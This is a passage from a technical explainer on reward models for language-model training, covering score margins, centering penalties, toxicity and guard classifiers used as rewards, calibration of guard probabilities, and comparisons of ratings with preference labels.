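| *UltraFeedback* | difference between the two responses' ratings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 |
| *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* | a continuous measure of preference strength calculated for each pair |
| *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* | the reward model's confidence |
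| Fang and colleagues | how much less probable the rejected response is as text |

*UltraFeedback* rescaled its margins because its data sets used different rating scales, and the mismatch could make training unstable. It set the margin to zero for data that had only rankings. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that on pairs with strong preferences, the training loss fell unusually fast while the loss on held-out data rose, a sign of overfitting. An adaptive margin alone helped only a little on these pairs because their responses already differed so much. It worked better with soft labels, which replace the certainty that response 1 won with a probability below one. Adding the margin to all the data also improved the model. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) likewise reports better accuracy and downstream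 results from margins based on confidence, but cautions that too large a margin penalizes small differences in quality too heavily.

*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to chatbots that play fictional characters, a task on which annotators often disagree. Its reward model keeps the text head alongside the scoring head. The margin is the text head's loss on the rejected response minus its loss on the chosen one. If the text head rates the chosen response as much more natural, the margin is large and training pushes the scores further apart. If it rates the rejected response as more natural, the margin is negative and training pushes less, which limits the influence of a label that may be wrong. The full method, which also adds automatically selected training pairs, ranked preferences 13% better than a plain Bradley–Terry model. Because the margin is largest where the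 model is already confident, it can reinforce an error that both heads share.

None of these variants has become standard. According to Lambert, Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank at larger scale. A developer who wants probabilities from a published reward model should still check whether its training used a margin, because nothing in the finished model shows it.

### Centering the scores near zero

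The comparison loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it does not fix their overall level. A pair scored 3.1 and 1.7 has the same loss, 0.22, as a pair scored 0.7 and −0.7. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) explains why this is a problem when developers combine scores from several reward models, for example by taking the lowest as a cautious estimate. The overall level for each prompt may differ from model to model. If one model's scores for a prompt are all four points higher than another's, the lowest score will nearly always come from the second model, whatever the two models have learned about quality.

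The remedy is a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) writes the complete loss as

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ · (r_chosen + r_rejected)²,

where λ is a small weight. If λ is 0.01, the pair scored 3.1 and 1.7 incurs a penalty of 0.23, and the pair scored 0.7 and −0.7 incurs none. Training therefore moves the chosen response above zero and the rejected one about equally far below.

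Unlike a margin, this penalty acts on the sum of the two scores and leaves their difference free. When each response belongs to a single pair, a sufficiently flexible model can bring the sum to zero and still set the gap to the log-odds, so σ(gap) still gives the preference probability. With rankings of three or more responses, the penalty also narrows the gaps, though only slightly if λ is small. For example, scores of 2, 0 and −2 give pair sums of 2, 0 and −2, and all three sums can be zero only if every score is zero.

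*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* used the penalty to train a reward model, built on the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B, that grades mathematical reasoning. The paper reports that the scores of good and bad solutions separated more clearly. Widening the gap between two scores does not lower the penalty, so the clearer separation probably comes from bringing the scores for different prompts to a common level. Without the penalty, a bad solution to one problem can score higher than a good solution to another just because the two prompts have different levels, which makes the scores of the two groups overlap.

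Ouyang and colleagues instead fixed the level after training, by subtracting a constant so that their labelers' demonstrations had an average score of zero. Subtracting a constant shifts all scores equally, so it doesn't change differences in level between prompts. The penalty can reduce those differences too, because it acts on every pair.

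## Scores for categories such as toxic and non-toxic

A reward model can also learn from labels on single responses. Annotators mark each response toxic or non-toxic, and the model learns to predict the label. Classifiers of this kind already exist for content moderation, so a developer can often download one and use its output as a reward without collecting preference pairs. The classifier usually outputs two logits, and the developer has to decide how to get a single reward from them.

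### Two logits and the log-odds of a class

If the classifier's logits are a for non-toxic and b for toxic, softmax gives non-toxic a probability of σ(a − b). Training minimizes the cross-entropy between this probability and the annotator's label. If the label is toxic and the classifier gives non-toxic a probability of 0.9, training raises the toxic logit and lowers the non-toxic logit, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.9. When that probability falls to 0.01, both gradients shrink to a magnitude of 0.01.

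As with preference pairs, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the share of labels. If the classifier cannot tell 100 texts apart and annotators marked 70 of them non-toxic, the loss on those texts is lowest when σ(a − b) = 0.7, which means a − b ≈ 0.85. The difference between the two logits therefore estimates the log-odds that a single text is non-toxic.

Zero log-odds therefore means that the text is equally likely to be toxic or non-toxic, and values for different prompts are on the same scale. When a model is trained on preference pairs, a raw score of zero has no meaning until the developer chooses a baseline, such as the score of a reference response. The even chance at zero log-odds assumes the same proportion of toxic texts as in the training data, but a developer can correct for a different proportion afterwards.

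### A hate-speech classifier as the reward

The standard teaching example is Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, an undated page in the documentation for TRL, a library for training language models by reinforcement learning. The page uses language models released between 2019 and 2022. The reward comes from a classifier built on RoBERTa, a small transformer that processes text but does not generate it. The classifier's model card, Facebook's *LFTW R4 Target*, lists 125 million parameters and about 1.2 million downloads in a month.

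The classifier's training data come from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021). Over four rounds with a model in the loop, trained annotators wrote and labeled about 40,000 entries, including about 15,000 challenging variations. Hateful entries make up 54% of the data, a far larger share than in comparable collections.

Hugging Face took prompts from a public collection and kept those with a toxicity score above 0.3, because the algorithm learns little from a policy that rarely writes anything toxic. The policy saw 10 to 15 tokens of each prompt and continued the text. The classifier then scored the continuation, and PPO used the raw logit for "neutral", the non-toxic class, as the reward. To test the result, Hugging Face gave the policies toxic comments from another data set, had them write 30 more tokens, and averaged the toxicity of 400 continuations.

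| Policy | Mean toxicity before | Mean toxicity after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 0.163 | 0.115 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 0.188 | 0.092 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 0.170 | 0.151 |

Toxicity fell by about half for the middle model and by a ninth for the largest, GPT-J. Scores for individual continuations have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the difference between two means of 400 continuations has a standard error of about 0.02. The drop for GPT-J is no larger than that and could be due to chance. The toxicity metric in Hugging Face's evaluation library uses the same hate-speech classifier by default. Because the policy was trained on that classifier's output, a lower score is weak evidence that people would find the text less toxic.

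Some learners who repeat the exercise have trouble interpreting the logits. In *Difficulty understanding Roberta reward model behavior*, a thread on DeepLearning.AI's course forum, Sabaina_Haroon posted the classifier's output for three sentences. The log-odds column is the first logit minus the second.

| Text | "Not hate" logit | "Hate" logit | Log-odds of "not hate" | Probability of "not hate" |
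|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I do not hate you" | 4.62 | −4.20 | 8.82 | 0.99985 |
| "I hate you" | 4.71 | −4.15 | 8.86 | 0.99986 |
| "I hate you and want to kill you Roberta." | 4.31 | −3.66 | 7.96 | 0.99965 |

"I hate you" gets a slightly higher reward than "I do not hate you", and the classifier still rates the death threat as almost certainly harmless. Another learner tried vulgar language and also got more than 99% for "not hate". Someone replying in the thread blamed the classifier's small size, but the definition of the category is more likely the cause. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators counted abuse as hate when it attacked people for a group characteristic such as religion or ethnicity, and none of the three sentences mentions a group. Training a policy on this reward would therefore do little to discourage threats against individuals.

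### Logit, log-odds, probability or log-probability

A developer can derive at least four different rewards from the same two logits. The table compares these rewards for two texts, whose non-toxic and toxic logits are (3, −1) and (4, 1).

| Reward | Formula | Text with logits (3, −1) | Text with logits (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic logit | a | 3 | 4 |
| Log-odds | a − b | 4 | 3 |
| Probability | σ(a − b) | 0.982 | 0.953 |
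| Log-probability | log σ(a − b) | −0.018 | −0.049 |

The raw logit is higher for the text with logits (4, 1), while the other three rewards are higher for the text with logits (3, −1). They differ because softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits, so adding a constant to both doesn't change the probability. Subtracting 2 from both logits of (4, 1) gives (2, −1), with the same probability of 0.953. Comparing (2, −1) with (3, −1) makes it clear that the first text has the weaker case for being non-toxic.

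The non-toxic logit can be split into two parts:

a = (a − b)/2 + (a + b)/2

Each category's logit is half its log-odds plus the average of the two logits. That average has no effect on the probability or the loss, so the labels don't determine its value. Each training example changes the two rows of weights in the final layer by equal and opposite amounts, so their sum stays at its random starting value, apart from any weight decay.

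Those starting values are usually small, so the average may be small too. In the forum example, the average is 0.21, 0.28 and 0.32 for the three sentences. The raw logit is close to half the log-odds and ranks the sentences in the same order, so Hugging Face's reward probably worked much like the log-odds. The log-odds are still safer, because a policy trained to maximize reward may produce texts that raise both logits without being any less toxic.

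The log-odds, the probability and the log-probability always rank texts in the same order, but the same improvement in a text can raise them by different amounts. The table shows how much the probability and the log-probability rise per unit of log-odds, for small increases.

| Log-odds of non-toxic | Probability | Rise in probability | Rise in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
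| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

If the reward is the probability that a text is non-toxic, it changes most for borderline texts and hardly at all for clearly toxic or clearly clean ones. With a log-probability reward, the policy gains a lot by making a clearly toxic text less toxic, and almost nothing more once the text is clean. A log-odds reward is equally sensitive at every level, so raising the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 points, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. This gives a steady signal, but it also rewards the policy for continuing to alter text that is already harmless.

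Hugging Face tried the probability of "neutral", the logarithm of the toxicity score, and the raw logit, and reports that training converged much more smoothly with the raw logit. It gives no figures and does not mention trying the log-odds. Saturation, where probabilities crowd together near 0 or 1, could explain the smoother training. The forum's three sentences differ by only 0.0002 in probability but by 0.9 in log-odds. Rounding can erase even that small difference in probability, because bfloat16, a compact number format common in model training, rounds every probability above about 0.998 to 1. Hugging Face's code converts the logits to a more precise format before using them.

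### Wrong class indices and mentions of identity groups

The hate-speech classifier stores "not hate" at index 0 and "hate" at index 1. Many other classifiers put the harmless class at index 1, and code copied from one of those would reward the policy for hateful text. The program would run without an error, and the reward would rise as usual while the text got worse. Some software returns the classes sorted by score, so position 0 holds the more probable class. Code that reads position 0 as "not hate" would then give a high reward to any text the classifier is sure about, hateful or not. A developer can catch both mistakes by reading the model's list of labels and scoring a few obvious examples before training.

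Toxicity scores can also be wrong when the code reads the correct index. Online comments that mention Muslims, Jews, Black people or gay people are often attacks on them, so a classifier trained on such comments can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. It then flags harmless sentences about these groups, and a policy trained on its output learns to avoid discussing them.

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tried to prevent this by training one network on six tasks, using a public set of 1.8 million comments. One task was to separate toxic comments from non-toxic ones, and another was to name the kind of toxicity, such as a threat or an insult. The other four were to recognize mentions of gender, religion, race or ethnicity, and sexual orientation. All six tasks shared the same transformer, but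 each had its own output layer. They wanted the network to represent the mention of a group separately from an attack on it. They trained on the five harder tasks for two rounds, then added the toxicity task for three more.

The network trained on all six tasks reached an F1 score of 0.894, against 0.766 for one trained on toxicity alone. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of toxic comments the network detects with the share of its flags that are correct. Faal and colleagues then used the toxicity output as the reward for GPT-2, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. They sampled 20 continuations per prompt and counted how often Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, rated at least one as toxic.

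| Prompts | GPT-2 before training | GPT-2 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| Non-toxic | 23.4% | 0.5% |

Toxicity also fell on prompts about every gender, racial and religious group tested, and it fell more than with three earlier methods. This test is stronger than Hugging Face's because the classifier that scored the policy was not the one used as the reward model, though the reward model's training comments came from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. The result doesn't show whether the policy still writes about these groups, since a policy that changed the subject whenever a prompt mentioned one would score just as well.

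The choice of training labels also affects what the probability means. The data set records the share of raters who found each comment toxic. Faal and colleagues labeled a comment toxic if at least half of its raters found it toxic and non-toxic if none did, and they left out the roughly 396,000 comments in between. The classifier was therefore trained without these ambiguous comments, and a probability of 0.5 does not mean that half of raters would object.

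The problem remains when reward models are trained on preferences. For *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote 370,788 explanations of why posts were or were not offensive, using more or less of what human annotators had noted about each post. General-purpose reward models gave lower scores to the better-informed explanations, which often had to name the stereotype behind the post. *HARM* introduces a reward model that reweights separate quality ratings and ranks such explanations better. *HARM* assumes that better-informed explanations are better, which a human check supported on average, with many exceptions.

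### Safety classifiers that answer in words

Newer safety classifiers are often language models that write their verdicts as text. Companies use these *guard models* to screen the prompts and responses of chat assistants. Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in 2025, receives a conversation and a list of unsafe categories. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* requires the first line of its answer to read "safe" or "unsafe" and a second line to list any categories violated.

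The model card for an earlier version, Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, recommends that developers who need a probability use the probability of the first token as the probability of "unsafe" and then apply a threshold. Developers can easily misread this advice, because if the model writes "safe" with a probability of 0.99, the probability of "unsafe" is at most 0.01, not 0.99. In *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, the user ctdfuji asked whether anyone had example code. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for these models returns the verdict and leaves the score empty, according to its documentation page *Llama Guard*.

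The usual method is to apply softmax to the logits of the two verdict words alone, as with a question answered "yes" or "no". Two complications can arise:

- **Several spellings.** "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are different tokens. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes IBM's guard models, adds up the probabilities of all the likeliest tokens that contain "yes", does the same for "no", and compares the totals. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.50, "yes" 0.20 and "No" 0.25, the first and last alone give 0.67 for yes, while the totals give 0.74.
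- **Labels longer than one token.** *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of a label's tokens and then rescales the products so that they sum to one over the labels. Suppose a model splits "unsafe" into "un", with a probability of 0.60, and "safe", with a probability of 0.95 after "un". The product is 0.57. If "safe" as a first token has a probability of 0.30, the probability of the label "unsafe" is 0.57/0.87, or 0.66.

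Developers see fewer token probabilities when a model runs on a company's servers. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek showed only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. If a verdict word isn't among them, the developer knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the least probable token shown. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) notes that repeated sampling can approximate the probabilities if a company reveals none. With 20 samples, however, the estimate can only be a multiple of 0.05.

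The threshold can differ from 0.5. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a lightweight guard for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt when the probability of "unsafe" reaches 0.43, a value chosen on separate data to balance missed unsafe prompts against false alarms. A stricter setting refuses at 0.35.

Guard probabilities are often too extreme. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) compared 13 guards on publicly available safety tests that the team had not used in its own training. The table shows seven of the guards with their expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency over bins of predictions.

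| Guard model | Average F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard, 8 billion parameters | 0.849 | 0.088 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 0.848 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 0.828 | 0.138 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5 billion | 0.823 | 0.118 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.781 | 0.095 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 0.758 | 0.127 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 0.746 | 0.119 |

Accurate verdicts do not guarantee accurate probabilities. Qwen3Guard has a much better F1 than Llama Guard 3 but a worse ECE. Some guards also classify the prompt when they should classify the response. Lek and colleagues attached the same 250 safe responses first to safe prompts and then to unsafe ones. The share classified as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. Used as a reward, such a guard would penalize a policy for a polite refusal because the request was harmful.

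LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues' own model, estimates how probable the text is given each label, "safe" or "unsafe", rather than the usual probability of each label given the text. Subtracting the log-probability of the text given "safe" from its log-probability given "unsafe" yields the log-odds of "unsafe", provided that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. Since every word counts toward the result, a single alarming phrase has less influence. In the test with the 250 safe responses, the model's share of unsafe verdicts rose by only 6 points.

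General models not trained as guards give less stable probabilities. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven models that read images and text whether an input was safe, using 15 wordings of the same question. For a single input, the probability of "unsafe" had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across wordings, depending on the model and test. For a typical wording, the models' average confidence was 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Averaging the 15 probabilities gave a lower cross-entropy than the best single wording in 13 of 14 cases, but took 15 times as much computation.

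A guard can also estimate the risk of a response still being written. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, had a chat model finish the same opening 16 times and a judge model mark each completed response safe or unsafe. If 12 of the 16 are unsafe, the training label is 0.75, and the cross-entropy is lowest when the guard's log-odds are 1.10. On one set of prompts answered by Qwen3-8B, ProbGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025, against 0.098 for the strongest competing guard. Part of this lead comes from the choice of test, because the competing guards had not trained on these labels and most were built to judge text already written.

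## Winners and losers as two classes, and ratings as labels

A developer can also ignore the pairing in preference data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, split each pair into two training examples, label the chosen response "won" and the rejected one "lost", and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and one response. The classifier's logit becomes the reward. This method needs no labels beyond the original preferences and, unlike the comparison loss, works with off-the-shelf classifiers such as decision trees.

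### The log-odds of beating a random opponent

A well-trained classifier estimates how often a response would win against an opponent drawn at random from the training pairs. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, this win rate is the average of σ(r − r_opponent) over all opponents, and the classifier's logit is the log-odds of that average.

Suppose half of the opponents have a raw score of −2 and half have a score of 2. A response scored 2 beats the weak opponents with probability 0.982 and the strong ones with probability 0.5, so it wins 74.1% of the time.

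| Bradley–Terry score | Win rate against the pool | Classifier's logit | Increase in logit from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | |
| 2 | 74.1% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 93.9% | 2.74 | 1.69 |
| 6 | 99.1% | 4.68 | 1.95 |

The responses scored 2 and 0 have a Bradley–Terry gap of 2, so people would prefer the first with probability 0.881. The classifier's logits for them differ by only 1.05, and the sigmoid of that gap is 0.741. A developer who puts the classifier's gap into the sigmoid will therefore underestimate how strongly people prefer the better response.

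The gap shrinks because the classifier has no information about the opponent. The opponent's unknown strength adds to the random error in the labels, so the same difference in quality produces a smaller difference in logits. The shrinkage is greatest for responses within the opponents' range of strength and almost disappears far above or below it, so multiplying the logits by a constant does not recover the Bradley–Terry scores.

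Sun and colleagues prove that the logit is at least the Bradley–Terry score minus a constant, which is 1.33 in this example. This bound alone does not guarantee that responses are in the right order. The order is right only if the responses face the same pool of opponents, because then a higher score improves a response's chances against every opponent and so raises its win rate.

A response and its opponents usually answer the same prompt, so the pool of opponents can change from prompt to prompt. On a prompt where the opponents score 2 and 6, a response scored 2 wins 25.9% of the time and gets a logit of −1.05. On the first prompt, a worse response, scored 0, gets a logit of 0. The classifier still ranks the responses to each prompt correctly, but a developer who keeps every response with a logit above −0.5 would keep the worse response and discard the better one. Plain Bradley–Terry scores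 are also hard to compare across prompts.

Unequal opponents within a single prompt cause worse errors. Suppose a data set compares a strong model's responses only with even stronger ones, and a weak model's responses only with even weaker ones. A response scored 2 that is always compared with responses scored 4 wins 11.9% of the time, while a response scored 0 that is always compared with responses scored −2 wins 88.1% of the time. If the classifier can distinguish the two kinds of response by their style, it will rank the worse one higher. The comparison loss avoids this error because it includes the opponent's score, but it still needs some comparisons that connect the two groups.

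### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues accept the distorted gaps because they think a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call *order consistency*. They compare this to ordinary classification, where developers use neural networks for their accuracy even though their predicted probabilities are often overconfident.

Ranking responses correctly is enough for best-of-N sampling, in which a developer keeps the highest-scoring of N responses. It is not always enough for reinforcement learning, even without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because training raises the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy can give a cautious answer that scores 2.2 or a bold answer that is equally likely to be right, scoring 4, or wrong, scoring 0. The bold answer averages 2, so the Bradley–Terry scores favor caution. With the opponents from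 the table, the classifier's logit is 1.19 for the cautious answer and averages 1.37 for the bold one, so the logits favor boldness. The two reward models train the policy to behave differently even though they rank the three possible answers identically.

Sun and colleagues also prove a guarantee for noisy labels. If annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, a model whose order agrees closely enough with the labels must also agree with the true order most of the time. Even in the most favorable case, however, the guaranteed accuracy exceeds 50% only if the model agrees with more than 98.4% of the labels. Human labelers agree with one another far less often than that, so the theorem offers no assurance for data they label. The case for the classifier therefore depends on the win-rate argument and on experiments.

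### Twelve thousand runs with simulated annotators

Sun and colleagues tested the method on responses from six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations written by GPT-4. The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data sets, which provided more than 40,000 training prompts each. Published reward models replaced human annotators. The researchers treated these models' scores as the truth and simulated an annotator who picked the higher-scoring response with probability σ(β · gap). Changing β varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%.

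The team compared three small reward models that used fixed numerical summaries of the text computed by Gemma 2B. The first was a neural network trained with the comparison loss. The second was a network of the same design trained to separate winners from losers, and the third did the same task with LightGBM, which uses decision trees. Each model chose the best of 500 responses to every test prompt, and the published reward model scored its choices. The team made more than 12,000 runs in total, with five random seeds for each setting.

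At the standard noise level, the classifiers generally chose better responses than models trained with the comparison loss, and they remained better as the number of labels varied from 5,000 to 40,000. Their performance also fell less as more of the labels were wrong. The comparison loss was better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

Human preferences probably fall in the noisier range. At Ouyang and colleagues' rate of agreement, a labeler disagrees with the majority on 16% to 27% of comparisons. But Sun and colleagues did not train the whole language model, as developers usually do, and doing so could change which method does better. They also used one default configuration for each method and did not tune it for each setting.

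The comparison loss probably did worse because, as Sun and colleagues suggest, estimating accurate probabilities is harder than getting the order right. Wrong assumptions can't explain the result, since the simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Best-of-500 selection tests only the order, so the results are not evidence that the classifier's logits would work better in reinforcement learning.

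The experiments also tested comparisons between responses to different prompts, which improved all three reward models. The gain was largest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and it mostly disappeared when the team paired the best of ten responses with the worst. Drawing opponents at random from the whole data set would also give every response the same pool of opponents, so none would face stronger opponents because of its prompt. The evidence is weaker for human labeling, since a simulated annotator only has to compare two scores.

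### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

A rating describes a response on its own, whereas "won" and "lost" describe it only in relation to its opponent. Annotators might score a response's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and a developer then trains the scoring head by regression, which minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

Researchers had found it hard to tell whether ratings or preferences make better reward models, because public data sets contained ratings for some responses and preferences for others. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both for the same responses. Annotators first rated each of two responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which was better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better). The team trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct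 on these labels and tested the resulting models on RewardBench.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Comparison loss | 91.5 |
| Comparison loss with a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparison loss weighted by preference strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then comparison loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then comparison loss with a margin | 93.0 |
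| Helpfulness regression, then weighted comparison loss | 93.7 |

The best regression model scores 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best model trained only on preferences scores 92.7. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so scores near 93 have a standard error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to report, which makes small differences even less reliable. They conclude that the choice between ratings and preferences matters less than whether training uses all the information in the labels.

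The weighted loss multiplies a pair's comparison loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. When all the labels for a pair have the same strength, the weight does not inflate the score gap as a margin would. When the strengths differ, the sigmoid of the gap gives a share weighted by strength instead of the share of people who prefer the response. For example, if eight in ten people slightly prefer response 1 and the other two strongly prefer response 2, the total weights are 8 and 6, and the gap that minimizes the loss has a sigmoid of 0.57 instead of 0.8.

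### What ratings cost and what they leave out

Both kinds of label took a lot of work. Wang and colleagues had three to five people compare each pair and explain their choices. Agreement on the raw preferences was only moderate, at 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The team kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and averaged them. It discarded the 10% of pairs on which even these three differed widely, and another 22% of the samples whose average rounded to no preference. These steps left 7,118 pairs and raised agreement to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings.

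This cleaning gives the model clearer examples but changes what its probabilities mean. After training on the remaining pairs, the sigmoid of the score gap estimates how likely the filtered group judgment is to favor a response. A random person would disagree with that judgment more often, so the probabilities will tend to be too extreme for predicting that person's choice.

An advantage of ratings is that each score can be interpreted on its own. In Wang and colleagues' helpfulness model, a prediction near 4 means perfectly helpful and one near 0 means not helpful. A developer can therefore discard every response that scores below 3, even when a prompt has only one response. The raw scores of the team's final preference-trained model ranged from −33.50 to 2.65 on RewardBench and have no such cutoff.

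Wang and colleagues call the regression scores well calibrated, by which they mean that the predictions usually stay within the rating scale and have a clear interpretation. A helpfulness score of 3 is not a probability, so a developer who wants to estimate how often people would prefer a response rated 3 to one rated 2 needs to fit another model to actual preferences.

Coarse ratings also miss differences that people notice in a direct comparison. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues tried converting rating differences into preference labels, but reward models trained on those labels performed comparatively poorly.

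The two kinds of label can complement each other. Training first on helpfulness and then on weighted preferences raised the RewardBench score from 92.7 to 93.7. The team gained another 0.4 points with ExPO, a technique that extends the change in the model's weights between the two stages further in the same direction.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one model on preference pairs and ratings in a single stage. The model has two scoring heads on one transformer. The first outputs one score and learns from preference pairs through the comparison loss, while the second outputs a rating for each quality and learns by regression. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, and the two data sets can contain different prompts and responses.

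This design suits the data that is usually available. Zhang and colleagues note that preference labels are easier to collect than detailed ratings, which are hard to scale when people write them and less reliable when language models generate them. In one setting, they combined 40,000 preference pairs with HelpSteer2, a set of about 20,000 human-rated responses.

| Starting model | Head | RewardBench, trained alone | RewardBench, trained together |
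|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | preference | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2B | ratings | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | ratings | 66.0 | 79.9 |

The joint model trained on both data sets and each separate model on only one, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. A developer who already has a small set of ratings and a large set of preferences would get the improvement either way. The preference head also worked better for training a policy. When Zhang and colleagues used it, the policy's scores from a separate, stronger reward model kept rising during training, whereas with an ordinary preference-trained model they eventually fell.

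### A probability for every rating

Regression predicts the average rating, which hides disagreement among annotators. If half of the annotators rate a response 4 and the other half rate it 0, the best prediction is 2, the same as for a response that everyone rates 2. A classifier with one class per rating can distinguish the two cases because it predicts a probability for each rating.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* builds such a model with nine ordered classes. It keeps the language model's text head, reads the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 as the next token, and rescales them to sum to one. The probability that response A beats response B is the total probability of all the combinations in which A's rating is higher:

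P(A beats B) = Σₛ P(A is rated s) · P(B is rated below s)

For example, suppose a scale has three ratings. A has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for ratings 1, 2 and 3, and B has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A wins with a 2 against a 1, or with a 3 against a 1 or a 2, so its probability of winning is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63. B wins with probability 0.11, and they tie with probability 0.26.

Bradley–Terry probabilities for the two responses sum to one, but these sum to 0.74 because the other 0.26 is the probability of a tie. If people must choose one response, the developer has to decide how to handle ties. Splitting them equally gives A a probability of 0.76, while leaving them out and rescaling gives 0.85. The training loss is minus the logarithm of 0.63, A's probability before either adjustment, so it treats a tie the same as a win for B. Two responses whose probabilities are spread evenly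 over all nine ratings would each have only a 0.444 chance of winning.

The method uses the average rating as the single reward, which gives 2.5 for A and 1.7 for B. Using the most probable rating instead lowered performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced many ties. With the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rating-based loss performed 1.1% to 2.1% better than the comparison loss across the benchmarks.

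The basic version learns from preference pairs, so no annotator assigns the ratings from 1 to 9. Training rewards the model for rating the chosen response above the rejected one, but doesn't determine what a 7 means. To tie the scale to quality, the researchers labeled each response bad, normal or good, corresponding to ratings 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. For general data, a language model assigned most of these labels and people made simple corrections, which is much cheaper than having several people rate every response.

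The researchers tested the three quality levels on RewardBench by adding up the rating probabilities within each level and comparing the results with labels verified by GPT-4o and people. The last column gives the usual RewardBench accuracy at picking the better of two responses.

| Qwen2.5 32B model | Accuracy on quality levels | ECE on quality levels | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 69.56% | 26.72% | |
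| Trained on preference pairs | 81.04% | 10.62% | 91.3% |
| Trained with quality labels as well | 90.90% | 5.18% | 88.9% |

Quality labels halved the expected calibration error (ECE) but lowered the accuracy on pairs by 2.4 points. The researchers suspect that errors in the machine-made labels caused the drop. On another benchmark, where each answer is objectively correct or incorrect, the same labels raised accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3%. The ECE was calculated for the probability that a response is bad, normal or good, so the probability that people prefer one response to another could be better or worse calibrated.

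A developer does not need quality labels for the whole data set. In a test on role-playing chatbots, the researchers combined about 31,000 labeled role-play examples with an equal amount of general preference data without quality labels. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.2 on a combined measure of ranking and identifying good and bad responses. A Bradley–Terry model scored 66.3, or 67.9 with a margin, and the rating model without quality labels scored 68.1.

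## Converting raw scores into probabilities

Most published reward models learn from preference pairs and return one raw score per response. Suppose such a model scores three responses to the same prompt: 2.1 for A, 0.7 for B and −0.4 for C. A developer can use these scores to compute the probabilities of several different events, but each calculation needs at least two scores for the same prompt.

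### Why a single score has no probability

Take a reward model r and add to its scores any function c that depends on the prompt x but not on the response y:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two responses to the same prompt, the new score gap is

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The comparison loss depends only on this gap, so r and r′ have the same loss on every preference pair for any c. They also rank the responses to each prompt in the same order. It is impossible to tell which of the two models is right by collecting more preference pairs of the usual kind.

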